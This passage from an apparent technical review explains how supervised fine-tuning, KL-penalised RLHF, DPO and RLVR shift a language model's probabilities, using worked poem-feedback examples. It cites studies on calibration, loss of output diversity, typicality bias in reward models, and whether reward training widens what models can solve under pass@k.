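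A test of typical examples has a similar ambiguity. Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 rate Bear and Knobe's descriptions of teachers, dogs, hospitals and other things. In 39 of 46 cases, its rating of how good or prototypical an example was fell on the ideal side of its rating of how average the example was. A teacher who inspires every student got 1 out of 7 for being average, 7 for being ideal and 6.5 for being prototypical. GPT-4 may have taken "prototypical" to mean exemplary rather than typical, and people's ratings also mix the two meanings.

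Asking separate questions would reduce the ambiguity. For dilemmas about reporting someone, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models separately whether reporting is right, whether people do it and whether the model itself would do it. For everyday quantities, researchers could ask for a randomly chosen person's actual amount.

They could also replace the model's report of the average with real statistics, since GPT-4's reports are not always usable. For daily servings of carbohydrates, it gave an average of 4.57 and an ideal of 139.5, which is presumably in grams.

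If a model's training text is public, researchers could test the frequency explanation directly. They could count the passages that mention an amount for each concept, separating averages, recommendations and other mentions, and then compare the model's samples with the amounts that follow similar questions in the text. If the two match, the lean comes from what people write. If the samples are consistently closer to the ideal, something else must be adding to the lean. For an invented concept like glubbing, researchers would have to change the training text instead, as Tong and colleagues did with invented people.

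### Evidence from newer models

The models in these experiments date from before 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the 500-concept test on newer ones. Recent studies of related questions have had mixed results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that when models wrongly identify a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity, their guesses tend to be concrete, positive, calm and common. This is consistent with models combining what is usual with what is good, but frequency alone could also explain it if positive words are more common in text.

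*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) instead found a pull towards the centre of human opinion. For 22 of 23 concepts, a person's answers were on average more similar to the models' answers than to other people's. People's answers also varied about 3.4 times as much as the models'. The paper suggests that preference training may pull models towards the average preference, but doesn't test this.

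The largest comparison of base and tuned models, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), used next-token probabilities rather than sampled answers to predict more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It compared 120 base models with their tuned versions. In games with several rounds, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. Ambiguous prompts can't easily explain this, because base models also did better in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt explicitly asked what a human would do.

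Tuned models did better on single-round games, by about four to one, and on choices between lotteries, by about two to one. Shapira and colleagues argue that people's behaviour in these simpler settings is closer to what theory recommends. In the single-round games, the tuned models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. This suggests that tuning moves predictions from what people do towards what they should do according to game theory. But tuning typically combined fine-tuning on example answers with preference training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reward from that of the chosen examples.

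## How do fine-tuning and reward move probability between continuations?

The effect of reward is hard to separate from the effect of choosing examples, partly because choosing examples is itself a way of rewarding them. Suppose developers collect replies to "Is my poem good?" in the usual proportions, with 60% "It is lovely", 30% "It needs work" and 10% "The second line does not scan", and then remove the praise. The remaining text is 75% "It needs work" and 25% "The second line does not scan". Supervised fine-tuning on this text uses the same log loss as pretraining, so the model's probabilities move towards the new frequencies just as they moved towards the old ones in pretraining.

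### Selection as reward

To write this selection as a reward, give each kept reply a 1 and each discarded reply a 0. Fine-tuning then maximises

Σ μ(y) R(y) log π(y)

where μ(y) is the share of reply y in the collected text, R(y) is its reward and π(y) is the model's probability for it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every positive reward is 1 and the text is fixed. A reward of 2 would have the same effect as including a reply twice.

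Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that this training also raises a lower bound on the model's average reward. Suppose the collected replies came from the starting model π₀ and a share c of them passed the test. After training, the average reward is at least

c × [1 + average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the kept replies]

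because any positive number x is at least 1 + log x. In the poem example, c is 0.4 and fine-tuning makes each critical reply 2.5 times as likely, so the bound rises from 0.40 to 0.77. The true average reward rises from 0.40 to 1.

Developers can repeat the process by sampling from the new model, filtering again and retraining. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that such methods tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, especially on reasoning, and that only the small number of rounds keeps the model near its starting point. When a pass-or-fail filter is applied to the model's own replies, those that pass keep their relative frequencies. "It needs work" was three times as common as the remark about scansion before the filter, and it still is afterwards. Developers can choose any frequencies for replies written by people or by another model.

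### One step of training with reward

Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes during training, while fine-tuning averages over a fixed set, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out. The simplest method, called REINFORCE, repeats a short loop. The model samples a reply, and the grader gives it a reward. The algorithm then works out which change to the weights would raise the log-probability of that reply, and changes them in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. This raises the average reward because of an identity known as the policy gradient:

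∇ E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)]

Here ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase in the weights, and E for an average over the model's own replies. The identity holds because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The right-hand side requires only samples and their scores. Nobody has to know how the reward depends on the words, so the grader can be a test suite or a person.

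Training usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. This leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. Suppose the scansion remark earns 1 and the other replies earn 0. A typical batch of ten replies contains one scansion remark, so the average reward is 0.1. The update raises the remark's log-probability with a weight of 0.9 and lowers the log-probability of each of the other nine replies with a weight of 0.1.

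If each reply has its own score under the softmax function, the average push on that score is

π(y) × (R(y) − average reward)

This gives +0.09 for the scansion remark, −0.06 for the praise and −0.03 for "It needs work". Because of the factor π(y), a rare reply gains probability slowly even when it is rewarded. If the reply starts at one in a million, the model almost never samples it, so its average update is only about one millionth.

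The same factor favours the more common of two equally good replies. Suppose both critical replies earn 1. The first push is +0.18 for "It needs work" and +0.06 for the scansion remark. If small updates of this kind continue until the praise has fallen to 1%, "It needs work" ends at 95% and the scansion remark at 4%. The ratio between the critical replies has grown from 3:1 to about 24:1. Every split between the two earns the same reward, so the reward does not restore the original ratio. A real network shares its weights between replies, so the exact figures would differ.

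*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. Wu and colleagues used the same correction to write the log loss as a reward. Here the correction would produce a 0/50/50 split, because it makes probabilities proportional to rewards.

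### The optimum with a KL penalty

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, which is the model before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's replies. It is zero if the two models agree. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The distribution that maximises this is

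π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r(y)/β).

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a short proof. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into J, the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

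J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So J is highest when π = π\*.

The table shows the optimum when the scansion remark earns 1 and the other replies earn 0.

| Penalty | "It is lovely" | "It needs work" | "The second line does not scan" | KL divergence (nats) |
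|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 0.07 |
| β = 0.25 | 9% | 5% | 86% | 1.58 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

At β = 0.25, a model that always comments on scansion gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.58, for a total of 0.42. The optimum gets an average reward of 0.86 minus a penalty of 0.40, for a total of 0.46. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the top-scoring reply, because any probability on the other two lowers the average reward.

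In this formula, β determines how much reward counts relative to frequency. A reward of 1 multiplies a reply's odds against unrewarded replies by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 54.6 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, the scansion remark becomes the most likely reply, but a rewarded reply that starts at one in a million still reaches only about 55 in a million. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two replies are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. The praise starts out six times as common as the scansion remark, so the two are equally likely at β = 1/log 6 = 0.56, and the praise remains more likely at any higher β.

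If two replies earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities in the optimum is the same as in the reference model, for any β. With a reward of 1 for both critical replies, "It needs work" would remain three times as likely as the scansion remark. GX-Chen and colleagues remove this influence of frequency by giving the rarer of two good replies an extra reward of β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. With an extra β log 3 for the scansion remark, the optimum at β = 0.25 gives each critical reply a probability of 49% and the third reply 2%. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, the change improved the quality and diversity of the outputs.

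### Reward as evidence

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret training as updating the starting model's distribution over texts on the assumption that the text is good by the standard of the reward.

In the recorded games from the discussion of reward-conditioned prediction, move B had a probability of 20% overall and 43% in games labelled as wins. If the reward for a move is the logarithm of its chance of winning and β is 1, move B also has a probability of 43% at the KL-penalised optimum, which fits this reading. With β = 1/3, its probability is 87%, the same as after three rounds of asking for a win and retraining. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats pretraining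 on text marked "good" or "bad" as another way of conditioning a model on human preferences.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, plain reward maximisation would collapse the model onto a single best output. Methods that match a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as RLHF. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF owes its success to distribution matching rather than reward maximisation.

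The argument gives a good reason to include the penalty, but the two descriptions are still compatible, because the same π\* maximises the penalised reward and is the Bayesian posterior. The Bayesian reading also gives little guidance on how strong the evidence should be. Developers choose β by what works, and a small enough β produces a posterior almost as narrow as the collapse that the penalty was meant to prevent. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain why average reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

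### Where training departs from the formula

The penalty is often very weak. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that value, if two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the higher-reward reply about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Some developers drop the penalty altogether. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, has none. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the top-scoring outputs. Real training runs stop long before that, so the number of training steps helps limit how far the model shifts, as β does in the formula.

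The type of penalty matters too. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some training code, including versions of the widely used GRPO algorithm, may accidentally estimate the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's replies instead of the trained model's. By their formula for the optimum under this penalty, the split between the poem replies at β = 0.25 would change only slightly, from 9/5/86 to 15/7/78. But for a rewarded reply that starts at one in a million, the optimum would be 75% instead of 55 in a million, because this penalty gives almost no weight to increases in a rare reply's probability. Training could approach that optimum only if it sampled the reply.

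When the reward comes from a learned model, that model's errors also enter the exponent. If it overrates a reply by 0.5, the reply's odds are too high by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.25 and by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.05. A stronger penalty (larger β) therefore reduces the effect of reward errors, but it also keeps more of the old frequencies. Reward errors are hard to avoid because the people who supply the data disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

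### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced a shortcut to the same optimum in 2023, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the model during training. Like RLHF, it starts from a standard assumption about raters, the Bradley-Terry model, in which their choices depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

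If the scansion remark has a reward of 1 and the praise has 0, raters choose the remark 73% of the time. The rearranged formula from the proof above expresses each reward through the optimal model's probabilities. It includes the term β log Z, but this is the same for every reply to a prompt and cancels when we subtract:

r(y) − r(y′) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π\*(y′)/π₀(y′))

DPO replaces π\* with the model being trained and adjusts the model's weights to minimize the log loss when the right-hand side is used to predict the raters' choices. If raters prefer the scansion remark to the praise 73% of the time, the odds of the remark against the praise become (10/60) × exp(1/β). These are the odds in the table, 23 to 51 at β = 1 and 86 to 9 at β = 0.25. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the objective determines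 the optimum, regardless of which algorithm is used to optimize it.

DPO departs from the formula in different ways. Raters often compare a given pair of replies only once. If the scansion remark wins its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies grows, so the best fit at any β is an infinite gap. Again, the end of training limits the change. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two replies, so both can become less likely while a third reply that no rater saw gains the probability they lose. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that found such shifts towards unintended outputs.

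### Frequency inside the reward

So far the reward has been independent of how common a reply is. But reward models are usually language models trained further on human preferences, so they may retain a bias toward common text.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and to the same question with "best" or "worst" in place of "greatest". They then used regressions to test whether a word's score rose with the logarithm of its frequency in English. Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could explain such a link, so they reran the regressions, controlling for each word's emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten models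 had a significant positive slope.

| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for sentiment removes much of the effect for the two positive questions, so common words probably scored well there mainly because they are cheerful. For the "worst" question, cheerful words are bad answers, yet the effect remains. This is the study's best evidence for a bias towards common words as such. The controlled regressions can use only words with a sentiment rating, which may also make a significant slope harder to find.

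Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the base models on which developers build reward models. Consistent with this, reward models with the same base ranked answers more similarly, even after accounting for their positions on a benchmark. The bias is far from absolute, since one model's favourite answers included "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. One-word answers also differ from the long replies that reward models normally score.

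The raters themselves may favour common text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and easy to process. They took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They then modelled the helpfulness rating as

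r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where r_true is how good the reply really is and π₀ is a base model's probability for it. A positive α means that raters give extra credit for typical text. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

If we put this reward into the formula for the optimum, frequency counts twice:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

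Suppose that all three poem replies are equally good and differ only in typicality. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the optimal probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%, the same as sampling whole replies at a temperature of 0.5. If β is a fifth of α, then γ is 6 and the praise gets 98%. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't remove the influence of frequency, because the reward itself favors typical replies.

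The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. Also, if two replies are equally correct, the clearer and better organised one may be both more helpful and more probable, and the raters would then be rewarding clarity. The result shows that human ratings rise with text probability, but not how much of that rise is due to bias.

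### Confidence and correctness

Reward training also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes an early example, in which the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after later training.

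In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the test to open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the smallest. Models with further training were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

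Log loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, so training with it tends to correct a model that gives its top answers too much probability. A right-or-wrong reward is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer, so it pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, even if the answer is right only 70% of the time.

Most comparisons between base and finished models mix several kinds of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the miscalibration comes from preference training rather than fine-tuning in general, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

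Miscalibration also has causes other than reward. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but they often gave other answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because a model can't correct its confidence in an answer it has yet to work out.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that RLVR also makes models far too sure of wrong answers, and argue that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Their method, which separates the two objectives, matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics and code with better calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state its confidence as a number after reasoning, and adds a proper score for that number to the reward for a correct answer. The model then earns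 the most reward on average by giving its best guess and reporting how confident it is in that guess, even if that is only 70%. This improved calibration, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

### How much variety is left

An objective that concentrates probability should also make a model's replies less varied. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) predicts this for maximising average reward, and the tuned models in the previous section did give less varied answers. But Karouzos and colleagues found that the reward stage can affect variety less than the training examples that come before it.

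One study compared versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights on 15 tasks, sampling 16 replies to each prompt and measuring how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think version learns to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version starts from the fine-tuned Think model and is trained further on examples from a wider range of sources. Both are then trained with DPO and RLVR. A third group, RL-Zero, skips fine-tuning on examples and DPO, and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the average change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

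| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Considering only the optimum of each objective, we would expect the reverse, because supervised fine-tuning matches frequencies and reinforcement learning without a penalty should collapse. But the two teacher models write in a narrow range of ways, so a model that matches their frequencies will have little variety. When fine-tuning continued on more varied sources, the Instruct model regained a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity towards that of the target text, depending on the model and the dataset.

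The RL-Zero result does not show that reward is harmless to diversity, because these models also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, so training had changed them less. The loss of diversity also depended on the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%. On the school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's diversity in the reinforcement-learning stage alone.

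Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these from lost correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct replies only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the model had mostly lost different ways of answering correctly. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained. Other studies have used "diversity" to mean other things, as *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) documents. One found that preference-tuned models wrote programs with less varied wording and structure but produced a greater variety of working programs, mainly because more of their programs worked.

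In creative writing, a narrower range is harder to justify as the removal of errors. The finished Think and Instruct models' stories were about 63% less diverse than the base model's, yet a judging model chose their stories more than 97% of the time. Each story may be better even if ten requests produce much the same story.

Stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not restore diversity, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues had more success by prompting for several replies with a probability for each, then sampling from that list. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request, and in one comparison it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

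In one experiment, models asked to name a US state kept answering with a few states, such as California and Texas. When asked for states with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large public training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The model could still report roughly how common each answer was, even though its usual answers no longer followed those frequencies.

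## Can reward teach continuations the base model almost never produces?

Training with reward reinforces only replies that the model samples, and a reply that starts with a probability of one in a million is almost never sampled. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on open models that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes correct solutions more likely only if the base model could already produce them, and that it often leaves the model able to solve fewer problems overall.

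### Counting many attempts

Their main evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If it solves the problem in 0.01% of attempts, the chance is 2.5%. Average accuracy hardly distinguishes the two cases, since the model nearly always fails in both.

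Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 16%. After training with reward, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 is 45%. The trained model stays ahead for up to six attempts per problem, but the base model is ahead from seven attempts on, so their pass@k curves cross. With 100 attempts, the base model averages 93%, while the trained model remains at 50%.

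Yue and colleagues found such crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models with up to 32 billion weights. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models solved. The base model solved 25 of these, and at least one sampled chain of reasoning was sound for 24 of them.

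Even random tokens would form a correct proof after enough attempts, so the claim makes sense only for realistic numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues used up to about a thousand. They also found that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an exception to the limit. Distilled models often solved problems that their base models could not.

### How solid is the crossing?

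Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asked whether the published data were strong enough to show a crossing. Many researchers took the crossing as established and argued about what it meant. Estimates of pass@50 and pass@51 reuse the same sampled answers, so a chance dip in the curve at one value of k carries over to the next and looks like a trend. Yang therefore required error bands that hold for all values of k at once, and counted a crossing only if the bands showed both a gain at some small k and a loss at some larger k.

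Only one of nine public models met this standard when tested at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. It passed narrowly, and no longer passed after a correction for testing many models. It was one of four models in the group that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The curves for all four visibly crossed, but the other three crossings did not meet the standard. The other results don't show that there was no crossing, because the tests were weak. For one of the nine models, Yang estimated that a test using 1,000 problems with 256 answers each would detect a loss of the size observed only 21% of the time.

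The token limit also matters because an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. DeepScaleR-1.5B is a reward-trained model with 1.5 billion weights. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, 12% of its answers were cut off, compared with 31% of its base model's. These cutoffs hid the advantage that the base model has when both models get many attempts. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossing at 8,000 tokens. One appeared at 16,000, but the evidence supported a crossing only at 32,000.

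Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
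| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The crossing is real but small, and it occurs in only some models. The two pairs of models differ in training as well as size, so we can't conclude that the crossing disappears in larger models.

### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

Yang found that reward affected hard problems very unevenly. ProRL's base model solved each of two problems from the same competition in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

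The loss at 128 attempts came from 33 problems (3.1% of the 1,060) that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. The figures imply that DeepScaleR also solved 12 problems that its base model never solved, and that ProRL solved 11 such problems. Across the models that crossed, the lost problems made up about 2% to 3% of the total. Yang reports that removing them eliminates every crossing. At the largest k, this result is guaranteed, because the removal excludes every problem on which the trained model did worse.

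The wrong answers are better evidence. On the lost problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL repeated the same wrong answer in 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. Nearly all attempts ended normally with a clear final answer, so running out of tokens doesn't explain the failures. Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to each of nine such problems from an earlier test. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens or fewer, and it did so in only 17% of attempts when given the first 4,096.

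Yang suggests that the outcome depends on how the base model's errors are spread. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each of two problems 10% of the time. On the first problem, its errors are spread evenly over 90 different answers, each with a probability of 1%. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer the other 90% of the time. If training sharpens the distribution as a temperature of 0.5 would, the probability of the right answer rises to 53% on the first problem and falls to 1% on the second. Rewarding correct answers raises both probabilities, but on the second problem it has to counteract the effect of sharpening.

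Public models differ in many ways besides reward, so Yang also trained several versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four versions used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. A fifth used supervised fine-tuning on 1,405 problems with reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, a typical GRPO version gained 23 points on the first attempt, while the fine-tuned version gained 12. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096. The fine-tuned version stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts and led it by 24 problems at 4,096.

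These differences are less than 1% of the problems, and only one GRPO version had a crossing that met Yang's full standard. Their direction fits what Yue and colleagues found for distillation. Reference solutions can contain steps that the model would rarely have written, while GRPO trains only on the model's own attempts. GRPO also reduced the average number of different final answers per problem from 18 to about 4, compared with 9 after fine-tuning.

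### Must a gain on one problem cost another?

If training found the KL-penalised optimum separately for every problem, the odds of a correct answer would rise by the same factor on each, so the model would not get worse at any of them. It can get worse at a problem only if training on other problems changes its answers to that one. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that such declines are unavoidable under certain assumptions.

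In Liu's theory, a model draws one strategy from a fixed list and applies it to whatever problem it gets. Suppose strategy A solves problems 1 and 2, strategy B solves only problem 3, and the model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. Its average success rate is 53%. Reward favours A because it solves more problems. If A's share rises to 90%, the average success rate rises to 63%, but success on problem 3 falls from 40% to 10%. The average chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts falls from 97% to 80%.

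The theorem assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Because probabilities add up to one, making some strategies more common makes others rarer, which lowers success on the problems that only those rarer strategies can solve. Raising pass@1 therefore always lowers success on at least one problem. To prove that the pass@k curves cross, Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. This holds for B in the example.

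The conclusion can fail if the strategies overlap. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each the best at a different problem, but one of them does nearly as well as the other two on the problems they are best at. Shifting probability to that strategy raises average success without lowering success on any problem.

Liu concludes that reinforcement can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the theory assumes that the list of strategies, and how well each one works, stay fixed during training. It therefore rules out a model discovering a strategy or getting better at carrying one out, and whether reward can cause such improvements is the point in dispute. Liu tested the theorem on artificial examples and compared it with published curves, but did not train a model. The theorem is better read as an explanation of how a crossing can arise than as a proof that reward adds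 nothing.

### A sentence the model never says

Benchmark problems differ in many ways besides how often the base model solves them. Clay and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of coverage, the probability the base model already gives to the rewarded output. They rewarded models for producing one sentence, a film quotation comparing life to a box of chocolates. The reward was all or nothing, apart from a deduction for extra words. They estimated each probability from 10,000 samples.

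| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing, so size doesn't explain the differences. Clay and colleagues also varied each model's starting probability of producing the quotation. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to produce it 14% of the time, reward raised the rate to 98.7%, but when they trained the model to avoid the quotation, the rate stayed at zero after reward. Since the model and the reward were the same, this is good evidence that coverage caused the difference.

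A small difference in coverage has a large effect on how often a sentence is sampled. In a group of eight samples, a sentence with a probability of 3.52% appears at least once 25% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.48% appears less than 4% of the time. If no sample contains the sentence, every sample gets zero reward and none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. Once the sentence gains probability, it appears more often and progress speeds up. Qwen2-7B made almost no progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly.

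The same thing happens with hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR has no successful reasoning to reinforce when a problem has no correct sample, although this is where a model most needs a new approach. But if coverage is good, simple methods may be enough. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove this for a much simpler learner that repeatedly chooses among many options. When enough of the options are nearly the best, the learner does well by favouring whatever has worked so far, without deliberately exploring. They offer this result only as an analogy to RLVR in language models.

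### Paying for partial success

Reward is called sparse if it is all-or-nothing and dense if it gives partial credit. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues based the dense reward on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. If the target were "The second line does not scan", a model that wrote "The second line does not rhyme" would earn 0.83 instead of zero. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 48.8% with dense reward, compared with 10.0% with sparse reward. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero even with dense reward.

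Dense reward made an even bigger difference on the competition problem described earlier, with a final success rate of 92.2% instead of 10.2%. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so at least one factor must be zero. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117 instead of 118.

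The dense reward came from a separate language model that checked each attempt for five milestones.

| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Starting a correct algebraic method | 0.05 |
| Finding the relations between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applying the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counting the pairs in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracting the duplicate pair (0, 0) | 0.25 |

A final answer of 117 earned a reward of 1, and 118, a known near miss, earned 0.6. The credit rose with each step so that the model gained more by continuing than by stopping early.

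The training was reinforcement in the sense that the model never saw a worked solution and had to write every step before the grader could give credit for it. Some of its final solutions also took a different route from the reference solution. But much of the knowledge about how to reach 117 came from the grader, because its designers had to solve the problem, break the solution into steps and anticipate the most tempting mistake. A sparse reward needs only a way to check the final answer, so it can be used on problems that its designers don't know how to solve.

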